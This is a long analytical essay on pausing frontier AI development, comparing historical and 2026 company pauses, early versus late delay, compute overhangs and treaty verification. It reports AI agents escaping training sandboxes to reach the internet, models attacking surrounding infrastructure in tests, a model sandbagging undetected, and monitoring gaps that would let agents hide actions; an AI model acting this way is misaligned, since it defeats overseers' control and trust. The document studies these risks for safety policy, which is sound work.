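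In a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of trials, while its successor, Astra, never did. The two-week pause should not be credited with this improvement, because OpenAI attributes Astra's alignment to several long-running projects, some of which changed the earliest stage of training. The pause did lead to stronger isolation and monitoring, which the company would probably have built more slowly otherwise.

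Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who saw the pause as a positive sign. For her, pacing means that laboratories give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, with no fixed length. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on both companies' pauses, points out that each company paused only the parts of its work that it could not trust until precautions were ready.

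### OpenAI's September pause and how it ended

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). The company said it would resume only when confident that it had "additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again as other problems emerged (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models*, 2026).

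OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Under stricter terms than before, it now conducts frontier training without internet access, and says it will continue to do so until it has adequate safeguards against unapproved actions online.

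OpenAI adopted such a blunt rule because of what it found during the pause. After the Hugging Face attack, it had reduced the connections between its training systems and the internet but kept some for measurement, logging and logins. It then set AI agents to attack these services. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, almost all of the services had weaknesses that gave the agents limited internet access. The August safeguards were an improvement but still left openings. The agents found no route that a model could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors, which suggests that the monitoring was stronger than the isolation.

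The search also turned up a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses, and its maintainers have since released corrected versions. So the 11 days helped people who have nothing to do with AI training.

Outsiders could not tell when the exit condition had been met. The public learned of the pause around 25 September and of its end only on 23 October, 22 days after training had resumed. Nobody independent had confirmed the repairs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a separate review. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

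The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, reported on 28 September, was different because it stopped a release instead of training. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says that OpenAI acted on its researchers' concerns and wanted to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. That is a reason to wait, but outsiders could not use it to judge when the wait should end. If the model came from the run that OpenAI had held back until 28 August, the stricter requirements did not produce a system that OpenAI was willing to release. Its tests did at least reveal the problem before release.

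### Anthropic's delay in November

Most of these pauses were reactions to something that had gone wrong. Anthropic's postponement of its next pre-training run (section 1) was not a response to any incident, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company wants better alignment and better protection for the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with progress by January, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026).

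By the end of November the company had fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its systems. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were following, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models.

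The vulnerability count shows how much work staff did but not how many serious vulnerabilities remain. Progress on alignment will be harder to measure. The standard of being "satisfied with progress" lets Anthropic reach either verdict in January, with a rival a few months behind and shareholders watching a newly listed stock.

### What the useful pauses had in common

The table covers the pauses whose end depended on something more than a date. The 2023 letter is missing because nobody paused.

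| Pause | Length | What had to happen first | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 7 months | Better evaluation of the hazards, or ways to prevent spread | The researchers at Asilomar |
| Gain-of-function funding | 38 months | A new federal policy | The US government |
| Anthropic's training environments, April | About a month | Each repaired environment passes review | Anthropic |
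| Anthropic's higher-risk environments, summer | Several weeks, longer for some | A working classifier, manual review for some | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's largest run, August | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's frontier models, September | 11 days | Confidence in additional safeguards | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's next pre-training run | At least 6 weeks | Satisfactory progress by January | Anthropic |

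These pauses all had a narrow subject and people whose job was to produce the result. None needed a theory of the hazard to produce something useful, since those people mostly built containment, monitoring or a review procedure, which can help even if the danger is poorly understood.

When a pause has a narrow subject, the next failure tends to occur just outside it. Anthropic secured its own systems, but its incidents occurred at an outside tester. OpenAI reduced its internet connections, but an agent then got out through a configuration error. This problem matters more with an AI system that searches for whatever people overlooked than with a hazard that doesn't, such as a bacterium.

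A firm date seems to affect how quickly a pause ends more than whether it produces anything. The Asilomar organisers had a meeting to prepare for, and the AI companies have competitors. The gain-of-function pause had neither, and it lasted more than three years. But a short pause limits people to what they can build quickly. Several weeks is long enough to build a classifier, but nobody expects it to be long enough to develop a theory of how goals form during training.

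The company pauses gained little time in the sense of section 1. At the rate Lifland estimated for Anthropic's six-week delay, a two-week pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by about a day. That rate may not apply to OpenAI's pause, which stopped a different stage of training and some internal tool use. Most of the benefit probably came from moving people and computing power to safety work, and from preventing new problems while staff fixed old ones. A company could move some of these people without a pause, but that may not be enough, as with Anthropic's environments, because reviewers cannot catch up while new material arrives faster than they can check it.

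Ending a pause gradually, rather than all at once, can also produce information. IT Brief New Zealand describes an earlier case in which OpenAI withdrew a model and then restored limited internal use of it. The company said that expanding access in steps let it find and fix gaps that its pre-deployment tests had missed.

### How much a few cases can prove

Every pause in the table that has ended produced something usable, but the company pauses are not independent of one another. They involve two companies with similar methods, and most of them followed the same summer of incidents. It is safer to count them as one case, which leaves three: recombinant DNA, gain-of-function research and the AI companies in 2026. If each had a 37% chance of producing something usable, all three would still do so about 5% of the time, so this record is compatible with a success rate well below half.

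The cases also cannot show which features made the difference. Testing whether a narrow subject matters would require broad pauses that began and then failed, and there are none here. The 2023 letter lacked a narrow subject, a responsible body and an exit test, but it also lacked anyone willing to stop, which would have been enough to make it fail. Successful pauses are also more likely to be remembered. People still discuss Asilomar half a century later, while a laboratory that stopped work for a month and learned nothing would have had little reason to publish an account. For 2026, nearly everything known about the results comes from the companies themselves.

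"Usable" also means very different things in these cases. The recombinant DNA guidelines did not need to stop an opponent, and the danger turned out to be smaller than people had feared. A larger danger would have been a much harder test of the precautions from those seven months. The companies' safeguards face systems that are getting better at defeating them, and OpenAI's first set lasted 23 days before an agent found a gap. These cases make it likely that a few weeks of focused work will improve the containment of current models, but they are only weak evidence about containing a system much more capable than the people who built its safeguards.

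## Is a month of delay worth more early or late?

The pauses of 2026 improved the containment of the models that existed then. A pause in 2023 would have given researchers weaker models to work on, while one in 2028 would probably give them much stronger models and AI assistants that could do more of the research. A month of delay may therefore be worth more at one time than at another.

*Slowing AI*, a series of posts about delaying the technology, concludes that time is roughly more valuable during "crunch time", the period shortly before developers deploy the most critical models. It finds the size of the difference unclear, even for a single goal. A delay counts as late if it falls during crunch time and early if it comes before AI systems can do much of the research.

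### The case for waiting

The researcher Carl Shulman argued for late delay in an interview with the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. He expects progress to speed up enormously, and a takeover to become a realistic threat, once AI automates AI research. Having six months instead of two for certain alignment tasks could then matter a great deal, because a misaligned system might be hacking the servers it runs on. Clear evidence of such abilities would also make governments much more willing to act. Shulman sided with the people who signed the 2023 statement comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons but didn't sign the letter asking for a six-month pause.

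In an online exchange, Wei Dai suggested several uses for an immediate pause, such as making AI systems better at philosophy. Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might progress, thought a pause might plausibly do ten times as much good for such work if it came when AI could help substantially. He would choose an international pause in two years over one now. He called all of this very tentative, and said a world about to agree on an international pause would still be better than the actual one.

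Davidson also thinks, as does Amodei, that a pause shortly after GPT-4's release would have produced almost nothing useful. But in 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote in *We're Not Ready* that researchers could already learn a huge amount about alignment from the best models of the time. So people who agree that a pause should wait for models worth studying can still disagree by years about when such models arrive.

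A *conditional pause* turns the preference for late delay into a rule. Development continues until a model reaches a set level on tests of dangerous abilities, such as copying itself to new machines without human help. The developer must then stop until it can show that the danger will not arise. Supporters expect such a pause to last longer than an unconditional one, because evidence of danger would make people more willing to continue it. It is also easier to agree on, since nobody has to stop anything they are already doing.

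The weakness is that the pause starts only if the tests detect the danger and the promise to pause still holds. Astra could underperform without being detected when OpenAI told it to, and Anthropic dropped its conditional pledge to pause. Regulators could set a low threshold to leave a margin for error, but the pause would then come earlier and lose some of its advantage.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith thinks it misleading to imagine one big pause after which the race resumes unaltered. He prefers restraint that applies again at each new level of capability, with a safety standard for moving to the next. Then nobody has to pick a single moment to slow down, although the later steps would probably take longer. Bostrom's slogan for moving fast and slowing down only near the end is "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

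### How far AI labour stretches a month

Suppose AI makes 80% of research work ten times faster and cannot speed up the other 20%. A project that used to take ten months would then take 2.8, with two months for the work AI cannot speed up and 0.8 for the rest. Each month of delay would therefore yield about 3.6 months of work at the old pace. This is Amdahl's law, which gives the multiplier as 1 / (s + (1 − s)/a), where s is the share of work that AI cannot speed up and a is the speed-up of the rest.

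With s at 20%, the multiplier can't exceed 5, however fast the AI becomes. AI that speeds up the rest of the work fortyfold gives 4.5 months of work per month, only about a quarter more than AI that speeds it up tenfold, and it is probably much more dangerous. On these numbers, the best time for a late pause is soon after AI becomes a strong research assistant, well before the last possible moment.

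If Davidson's factor of ten came from speed alone, the stubborn share would have to be below 10%. The share could be higher if working on better models also makes the research more valuable, which he may well have had in mind. Nobody has measured the stubborn share for alignment research, though the long experiments that Chen and colleagues expect would increase it.

### Rivals get faster too

AI labour also speeds up capability research, so a company that waits alone may lose its lead faster. Suppose a rival needs six months at the present pace to catch up with the leader. The table shows how long the leader can wait before that happens and how much safety work the leader can do in that time, using the multiplier of 3.6 for late delay.

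| When the leader waits | Speed of the rival's progress | How long the lead lasts | Safety work done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Present pace | 6 months | 6 months |
| Late | Present pace | 6 months | 21 months |
| Late | 2 times faster | 3 months | 11 months |
| Late | 3.6 times faster | 1.7 months | 6 months |
| Late | 5.3 times faster | 1.1 months | 4 months |

If AI speeds up the rival's capability research as much as the leader's safety research, the lead allows the same six months of safety work whether it is used early or late. The last row shows a case where AI cannot speed up 10% of capability research and 20% of safety research. The larger share for safety seems plausible because capability is easier to measure. In that case, using the lead late allows less safety work than using it early.

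A late delay looks better if the leader gets the best tools first and keeps them to itself. Its lead then grows before it stops, and its rival progresses more slowly during the delay. But companies sell access to their models, and rivals can use those models for their own research.

Shulman worries most that if only the companies that fear AI most pause, the least worried ones will gain influence, and he sees the same problem with countries. He would like an international deal that regulates the pace of AI development when AI is close to automating AI research. Failing that, he prefers a race between large blocs in which the leader is far enough ahead to spend six or twelve months on safety. He ranks a close race between companies last.

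An international pause avoids most of this problem, but secret projects could still catch up. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leaders' computing power would match a paused frontier in a little over two years, or in about seven months if AI made the project's research 3.6 times faster. Carlsmith says a pause might slow the improvement in algorithms considerably, because fewer people and chips would be devoted to it.

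### Work that takes calendar time

People should start with the 20% of the work that AI cannot speed up. In the ten-month project, researchers who finish those two months of work in advance leave only 0.8 months for crunch time. If they instead spend two early months on work that AI will later do ten times faster, they save only 0.2 months of crunch time. An early month is therefore worth a full late month if it goes to work that AI cannot speed up, and a tenth of one otherwise.

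Much of this slow work happens outside the lab, such as passing laws and building the technology to verify a US–China deal. Karnofsky thought in 2023 that companies were far from having the information security they needed, and that fixing this would take time. Training new researchers also takes time. But some slow work, such as observing how a dangerous system behaves over months of use, can't start until that system exists.

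Dai raises the harder problem that people may be unable to judge AI's answers to conceptual questions. Training an AI system takes large amounts of data or quick, easy feedback, and neither is available in philosophy or long-term strategy. AI could become excellent at mathematics, coding and persuasion while remaining poor at these subjects, and it might set them back by convincing people of bad arguments. Alignment has conceptual parts too, such as deciding what would count as evidence that a system shares human goals.

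Davidson was less worried. He thought AI might speed up philosophy more than science, because philosophy needs only thinking and science has to wait for experiments. He also thought AI systems had been fairly good at philosophy so far. But fluent answers would look good to both men, and Dai's concern is that people cannot tell fluent answers from correct ones.

If half of alignment research is conceptual and AI cannot speed that half up, the multiplier falls from 3.6 to 1.8. If people also do the conceptual work at half their normal pace, because they spend so much time refuting plausible mistakes, the multiplier falls to 0.95. A late month would then achieve slightly less than a month of ordinary human research.

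Dai would use an early pause to build AI systems that were competent at philosophy and strategy, and would end it once they were built. Those systems would then help during later pauses. Davidson doubted that researchers could build such systems with the AI of the time.

### A pause that comes too late

The researcher Katja Grace argues in *AI pause the case for ASAP* that AI development should stop at once. She says governments and companies cannot stop it at a precise moment, so it would become dangerous while they tried. She adds that people cannot tell how dangerous the newest models are, so anyone who waits until they are sure will act far too late.

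A commenter on *AI pause the case for ASAP* described how a treaty would probably come about. Supporters would have to win over politicians and the public, work out details such as how to track chips, and get through a failed first round of talks. Governments might then agree to a pause that starts two years later. Another commenter thought the US government could act much faster in an emergency, citing its recent restrictions on Anthropic's Fable model. But those restrictions applied to the model's release, and someone replied that stopping releases while development continues may be worse than useless.

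Commercial pressure could also make a late pause harder. AI that can do most jobs would be worth far more than present AI, so companies and their investors would lose more by stopping. With strong AI assistants, small groups could do research that now needs a large team, and inspectors would find that research harder to detect. But people who lose their jobs to AI would probably support a pause.

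If a late month is worth 3.6 early ones, a late pause is the better bet as long as it is at least 28% as likely to happen as an early one. At Davidson's factor of ten, 10% is enough. This comparison doesn't automatically favour an early pause, because that is unlikely too, and nobody paused in 2023.

### Whether early and late delay compete

Whether early or late delay is worth more matters most if people have to choose between them. Davidson tends to assume that only a limited amount of pausing is possible, so people should use it when it does the most good. Grace rejects this idea. She expects a first pause to make a second more likely, because governments would have built the machinery for pausing and the public would have seen that a pause can be done.

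*Slowing AI* argues that a company that uses up its lead now cannot use it later. Political support isn't used up in the same way, and a policy that slows dangerous AI today would mostly make similar policies more likely in future. The effect on the lead also depends on how AI is slowed. A temporary ban on the largest training runs lets followers catch up, whereas making computing power more expensive slows everybody about equally. Restricting the spread of ideas slows followers more, which preserves the lead for crunch time.

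Much of the disagreement comes from mixing up these two kinds of pause. A commenter told Grace that people who say a pause can last only a few months usually mean one that rivals don't join. Shulman also objects mainly to voluntary and unilateral pauses, and he said he might think differently about a binding agreement among the great powers. He supported requiring companies to report on powerful new models, since that gives governments a chance to intervene later without using up any lead.

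An early pause that seems pointless can reduce support for a later one. Davidson worries that people would see nothing concrete come out of an early pause. Commenters on Grace's post compared a pause with Covid lockdowns, which may have left the public less willing to accept such measures again. Others replied that a halt to AI research would hardly affect daily life. One commenter was 50–50 on whether pausing early makes a later pause more or less likely.

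An early pause can be worthwhile despite this uncertainty. At a multiplier of 3.6, a year-long late pause yields about 43 months of work, while a three-month early pause yields three months. The early pause therefore does net harm if it lowers the chance of the late one by more than seven percentage points. If it is equally likely to raise or lower that chance by the same amount, those effects cancel out on average, and the early pause still adds three months of work.

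Past pauses slightly support Grace's view. Gain-of-function research was paused three times between 2012 and 2025, and OpenAI paused twice in 2026. A new incident prompted most of the later pauses, so these cases show only that one pause doesn't necessarily prevent another.

### What later arrival does to the outcome

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) addresses the related question of whether people trying to reduce the risk should plan for AI research to become fully automated in 2027, 2035 or 2045. Forethought, a research organisation, measures the leverage of such work by multiplying how much it reduces takeover risk by how good the future would be without a takeover. People who focus on 2027 because the risk is highest in that scenario leave out the second factor.

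Two of its researchers separately estimated that a future without a takeover would be 30% to 50% better if automation came in 2035 than if it came in 2027, because society would have more time to prepare and a small group would be less likely to seize power. They also estimated that 2035 would be 55% to 90% better than 2045, because greater Chinese influence would outweigh these benefits by then. On this basis, reducing takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 one.

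Forethought thinks that experienced people who can start now may well manage this, and that donors will find more good uses for their money with a later date. It calls the note rough and says that estimates made on a different day might have put 2027 ahead.

If the estimates applied to deliberate delay, they would be a strong argument for delaying early. For someone who thinks humans have a 60% chance of avoiding a takeover, making the futures where they avoid it 30% better is worth as much as raising that chance to 78%, even if alignment is no closer to a solution. But the 2035 scenario looks good partly because AI is hard to improve, which both delays its arrival and slows its development at the end. A pause doesn't make AI harder to improve, so it could provide the extra years of preparation without that slowdown.

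Early delay also gives safety work time to gain people and money. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At that rate, its resources would multiply by two to six over eight years. A single year would add only 10% to 25%, which is small next to a multiplier of 3.6.

### If the delay ends without a solution

In section 3's worked example, a year of research reduced takeover risk from 40% to 26% if all the gains carried over to the dangerous system, and to 33% if half did. Suppose half the gains from an early year carry over, and all the gains from a late year do. Suppose also that each further year of work in the late pause reduces the risk by the same proportion as the first. The table compares one late year with one early year, neither of which produces a solution.

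| Work done in the late year | Takeover risk after it | How likely the late pause must be, compared with the early one |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 years | 9% | 23% |
| 1.8 years | 19% | 34% |
| 0.95 years | 27% | 54% |

If no solution arrives, late delay is worth more than early delay in all three rows, provided that it is likely enough to happen. This holds even if AI does not speed up the work overall, because late research can be done on the right systems. Someone who thinks a late pause is only a fifth as likely as an early one should prefer the early one in all three rows. The assumption that late gains carry over in full is also generous. If the most capable models have learned to hide their goals by then, a year of late delay might produce mainly false reassurance.

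An early pause that fails can also leave people more time to respond than a late one. After a late pause, the next model may be the first that can take over, so there is little time left to act on what the research found. After an early pause, development still has to reach crunch time, and people could use that interval to correct mistakes, put new laws and monitoring into operation, and try to pause again. Computing power that accumulated during the pause could shorten the interval, however.

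## Can a pause that ends without a solution leave things worse?

Companies keep buying chips during a pause, and chip makers keep improving them, so conditions have changed by the time developers resume work. A fair test therefore compares outcomes with and without the pause at the same level of AI, even though developers reach that level later if they pause. A pause that produced no solution did harm if, when developers build the next dangerous model, people have less time to react, weaker safeguards or more reckless rivals than they would have had without it.

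### What stays and what goes

| What people have during the pause | What happens when it ends without a solution |
|---|---|
| Published research | It stays, though some of it may not fit new model designs |
| Devices for verifying a deal | The designs stay, but installed devices need continued access |
| Trained safety staff | They stay in the field unless capability teams hire them |
| Precedent | It stays, and may make the next pause easier or harder |
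| A company's lead | Rivals who kept working have reduced or erased it |
| Political will | It fades, or a new incident revives it |
| A treaty | Its limits and inspections end with it |

Some of the lasting gains depend on the others. Inspectors need a treaty to enter a foreign data centre, so monitoring devices become useless to them once a government shuts them out, though engineers could still install the devices much faster under a second deal. Safety staff also help less if the companies that employ them have fallen behind.

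### How big the jump could be

Suppose the computing power used in the largest training runs would grow fivefold a year, but governments freeze it for two years. Without the freeze, the largest runs would have become 5 × 5 = 25 times larger than the limit. If governments then lift the limit in a single day, companies can jump straight to runs of that size without building and testing the models in between. The unused capacity that allows this jump is called a *compute overhang*.

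The 25-fold figure assumes that companies keep expanding their data centres at full speed while the limit holds. Nora Belrose notes in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that chips' performance per dollar doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, better chips would account for a factor of only 1.7 over two years. The remaining factor of 14 would have to come from buying more chips and devoting more of them to a single run. Companies would buy some of these chips to serve customers, but investors might not pay for the rest if nobody knew when training would resume.

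Short pauses leave almost no overhang. At fivefold annual growth, a six-week delay like Anthropic's leaves room for a 20% jump, and an 11-day pause like OpenAI's leaves room for a 5% jump.

The historical evidence for overhangs is thin. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) looked for similar jumps in other fields and found none. In the LessWrong discussion of the post, one contributor accepted land speed records as a partial example, though the jump did not last and few people were trying. The US navy between the world wars looked somewhat similar, but other great powers' navies did not, and a navy's size depends mostly on the international situation. This is modest reassurance at best, because few technologies have had one input frozen by law while the others kept improving.

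Governments can limit the jump by raising the ceiling gradually. The table shows how fast the largest runs would grow after a two-year freeze, depending on how long they take to rejoin the old trend.

| How governments lift the limit | Growth in the largest runs |
|---|---|
| All at once | 25-fold immediately |
| Rejoin the trend after 2 years | 25-fold a year |
| Rejoin the trend after 4 years | 11-fold a year |
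| Rejoin the trend after 8 years | 7.5-fold a year |
| Never rejoin the trend | 5-fold a year, as before |

Belrose objects that even a gradual release lets computing power grow faster than it would have without a pause. That is true of every row except the last, where the largest runs stay two years behind the old trend permanently and never grow faster than before. But companies would then be using 4% of the computing power available to them for a run, so a government that abandoned the ceiling at any point would allow the whole 25-fold jump.

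### A pause in which nobody learns anything

Gan examines the extreme case in which researchers learn nothing during a pause. He uses the scenario from section 2, in which full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything in 18 months. Compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research.

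If a company pauses for a year at the start of this period, it has four times as much compute when it resumes. By Gan's formulas, it then makes the same progress in about 11 months instead of 18, so the 12-month pause delays the end of the period by only about five months.

An early pause still lowers the risk in his scenario, from 75% to about 70%, because the company spends less time running each dangerous model on the way. If the pause starts after about month 13, the risk rises, because the company is running a much more dangerous model while it waits.

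The result also depends on Gan's assumption that a given advance is equally dangerous whether developers make it quickly or slowly. People who worry about overhangs reject that assumption. If rushing makes an advance much more dangerous, the early pause could add risk too.

An overhang can even help if a rule limits the pace of development after the pause. In Gan's scenario, a company that waits one year can then follow the original 18-month schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and could put the other three-eighths into safety research. Without such a limit, it could use that compute to rush development.

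### Belrose's argument and the replies

Belrose, writing when GPT-4 was the strongest model, expected a pause to do damage both while it lasted and when it ended. In her view, alignment research depends on feedback from testing ideas on models and correcting what goes wrong, and a pause would restrict researchers to models they could already align fairly well. She compared this with the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose system to study and relied on theory, toy experiments and philosophical argument. She thought that work had achieved very little and had left behind some misleading ideas.

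She expected the end of the pause to be worse. She attributes almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment to fast takeoffs, in which AI becomes far more capable so quickly that people have no chance to correct mistakes. By default she expected gradual progress, partly because each increase in computing power brings smaller gains. But after ten years of hardware progress, chips would provide 16 times as much computing power for the same price, and after twenty years 256 times. Existing models would also improve during the pause, because cheaper chips would let them compare more ideas before answering.

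These claims are in tension. If extra computing power brings sharply diminishing gains, a 16-fold or 25-fold increase produces a smaller jump in ability than one might expect. That jump could still be dangerous if models are already close to being able to take over.

Events in the summer of 2026 support part of her case and weaken another part. She found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be much better aligned, yet its successors attacked real companies during tests. Researchers probably could not have discovered those failures by studying GPT-4, which supports her view that they need strong models. But a pause today would leave them with these later models, which have plenty of failures to study, so the comparison with the years before 2020 no longer fits well. It would fit better the longer a pause lasted, because automated researchers can already reduce some measured failures within days,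 and after several years there might be little left to learn from the frozen models.

One commenter replied that the failure of the older theoretical work does not show that current methods are succeeding. Training a model to be polite might only teach it to play a pleasant character, without changing what it would do with more power.

David Manheim, another participant in the 2023 debate, called the pause Belrose attacked a straw man. He wanted a stop-gap while governments built permanent rules for dangerous models, and he agreed that stopping briefly and then removing all limits would make a fast takeoff more likely. Belrose answered that calling a pause a stop-gap does not guarantee that permanent rules will follow. She has a point, because a pause meant to lead to a treaty becomes the pause she describes if the talks collapse. Manheim thought even failed diplomacy usually leaves something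 useful. He could not think of many treaties or negotiations that had backfired, and he cited the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, which failed to outlaw war but changed how states thought about it.

### When only some developers stop

Zach Stein-Perlman, who also took part in the debate, worried most about a slowdown that only partly succeeds. He thought a slowdown would probably do more harm than good if it covered only some countries, ended too early, was easy to evade, or slowed mainly the leading or most cautious companies. Such a slowdown would bring more companies to the frontier, give the careless ones more influence and build up an overhang. Powerful AI would arrive later, but the critical period before it would be shorter.

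Someone replied that the leading companies were so far ahead that this mattered less, and that a moderately successful policy could grow into a better one. Stein-Perlman agreed only for steps that clearly lead to better policy, such as worldwide monitoring of computing power and tests of models during training.

How quickly a cautious leader loses its place depends on how much its rivals learn from it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that is six months behind and gets about 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stops, the follower has less to copy as it gets closer, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six. On these assumptions, a leader can also slow down drastically without being overtaken if it keeps at least 0.9% of its compute on capability research, but its lead still shrinks, which leaves less time for any later pause. The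 81% is an output of the model, not a measurement, and the leader's position is much weaker if rivals rely more on their own research than the model implies.

Belrose expects that the least cautious researchers would take jobs abroad, possibly working remotely, and that illegal laboratories would rent computing power in countries that had not paused. As those countries caught up, the pausing governments would come under pressure to end the pause quickly. A gradual release is therefore least likely when a pause fails because of competition, which is also when the overhang is likely to be largest.

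### Hidden projects and cheaper chips

An agreement between the leading countries removes most of that competition, but it gets harder to enforce over time. In Gan's scenario, both countries stop while their computing power keeps growing. A follower that cheats from the start needs 12 months to reach the level at which the leader stopped. If it starts cheating after a year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. Inspectors who take ten months to detect cheating would therefore catch it in time at the start of the agreement, but not a year later.

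Gan then estimates how long both governments would still find it worthwhile to pay for enough monitoring. In his example, this is just under 19 months, rising to about 25 if both also keep up verified safety research, and about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. The values he assigns to each country's interests are illustrative, so the direction of these changes is more informative than the exact durations. He also finds that a cheating follower can overtake the frozen leader and still lose the race, because the leader does research much faster after it restarts. Cheating therefore matters most if even a brief lead would be decisive.

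Scott Alexander gives the participants in a deal more time, arguing in his Astral Codex Ten account of *AI 2040* that they should use it within a decade or two and that agreements tend to break down. An agreement can collapse for reasons unrelated to its subject. The START treaties limited US and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, but Russia suspended New START in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine, and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years before the United States withdrew under a new president.

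Alexander's other limit comes from hidden chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country that hid the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The estimate Carlsmith cites in section 6, that the computing power needed for a given level of AI halves every eight months, suggests a shorter time. A project with 1.5% of the leaders' computing power would need about six halvings, or four years, to match a frozen frontier. Matching the frontier is easier than gaining a decisive advantage, and an effective pause would slow the halvings. But if hidden projects keep improving their methods at the old rate, the estimate of more than a decade is too long.

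As hardware gets cheaper, many more people will eventually be able to cheat on a pause. If hardware prices fall at Belrose's rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $60 million in ten years. If better methods also halved the required computing power every two years, the run would cost about $2 million. Alexander argues that once a university-sized machine can train a dangerous model, countries can no longer rely on inspections, because anyone could hide a few scattered supercomputers.

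The most serious risk of a long pause may be that many more groups could build a dangerous model once it ends. Without a pause, a handful of companies would be the first to build one, and governments know where to find them. If a pause collapses after fifteen years, hundreds of groups might be able to build one soon afterward. A second agreement would then be much harder to verify than the first.

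### Side effects of asking for a pause

Bostrom lists further ways a pause could backfire. Poorly designed rules could add paperwork without reducing the real risk. An exemption for national security could push research into the military, where the public sees less of it and developers may care less about alignment. A pause could cause a recession that makes people more hostile to one another. It would also prolong the dangers of existing AI, some of which a more advanced system might help reduce.

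Some of the harms on his list could happen without a pause. If people call for a pause, nobody stops, and no catastrophe follows, the public may stop believing them. A campaign could turn some supporters violent, or lead companies to unite against their critics and marginalise their own safety researchers. It could also convince governments that AI is strategically vital and make them race harder.

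The 2023 letter is a test of these fears. Nobody paused and no catastrophe occurred, yet three years later more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked for the option to slow down. The letter's failure evidently did not silence them, though the incidents of 2026 may have restored credibility that the warnings had lost. Bostrom also mentions possible benefits of failure, such as more money for safety research as a milder alternative to a pause.

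### The pause that never ends

A pause could also continue after it has stopped being useful. In 2023 Matthew Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would restrict advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. The pause on recombinant DNA research ended after months, but other pauses led to lasting restrictions. The 1958 halt to above-ground nuclear tests became a treaty in 1963, and Germany's three-month halt to some of its nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident became part of a complete phase-out.

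Governments might find it especially hard to end a pause on AI. Barnett doubts that anyone could prove a new system safe if it might be hiding its intentions, so a pause that required such proof could last for decades. Each extra year also adds to the overhang, which gives governments another reason not to restart. To maintain the pause, they would need increasingly intrusive controls as the necessary hardware became cheaper. If a ban made chips ten times more expensive, progress that halves the cost of computing every 2.5 years would cancel the increase in a little over eight years.

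Belrose sees this as a reason to oppose even a successful worldwide pause. In the discussion of her essay, she put the chance of tyranny at 30% to 40% if enforcement worked, and the risk of existential catastrophe from failed alignment at only 1% to 2%. Someone who accepts the 40% takeover risk in section 3's example would weigh these dangers very differently. Manheim replied that agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons had mostly worked without producing a world dictatorship. However, those agreements restrict rare materials and large facilities, so they are a good guide to a ban on giant data centres but not to one on ordinary computers.

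An indefinite pause prevents a takeover for as long as it holds, and people could value that even if they never solve alignment. But a very long pause needs more enforcement every year, and the longer it lasts before breaking, the larger the overhang and the more people can exploit it.

### When a failed pause still pays

The figures from section 6 allow a rough comparison of the gains and the harm. Suppose a one-year early pause produces six months of useful work, because half of the gains carry over to the dangerous system, and each month of crunch time produces 3.6 months of useful work. The pause then does net harm if it shortens crunch time by more than 1.7 months. In Gan's scenario, a year of accumulated compute can shorten the final period of development by almost seven months if companies may use it freely. The pause would then gain six months of work and lose about 24.

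If governments instead raise the ceiling at the old rate, crunch time stays as long as it would have been, and the six months are a clear gain. So governments need to plan for the pause ending without a solution. They have to keep the ceiling and the inspections in place when it ends, even if they agree on nothing else. Each government also has to believe it can respond in time if the other stops complying.

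A pause can still help despite a much larger overhang if people spend it on the slow work from section 6 that AI will not speed up, such as building verification devices. The gain disappears if they finish the work but lose access to the data centres where they need to use the results.

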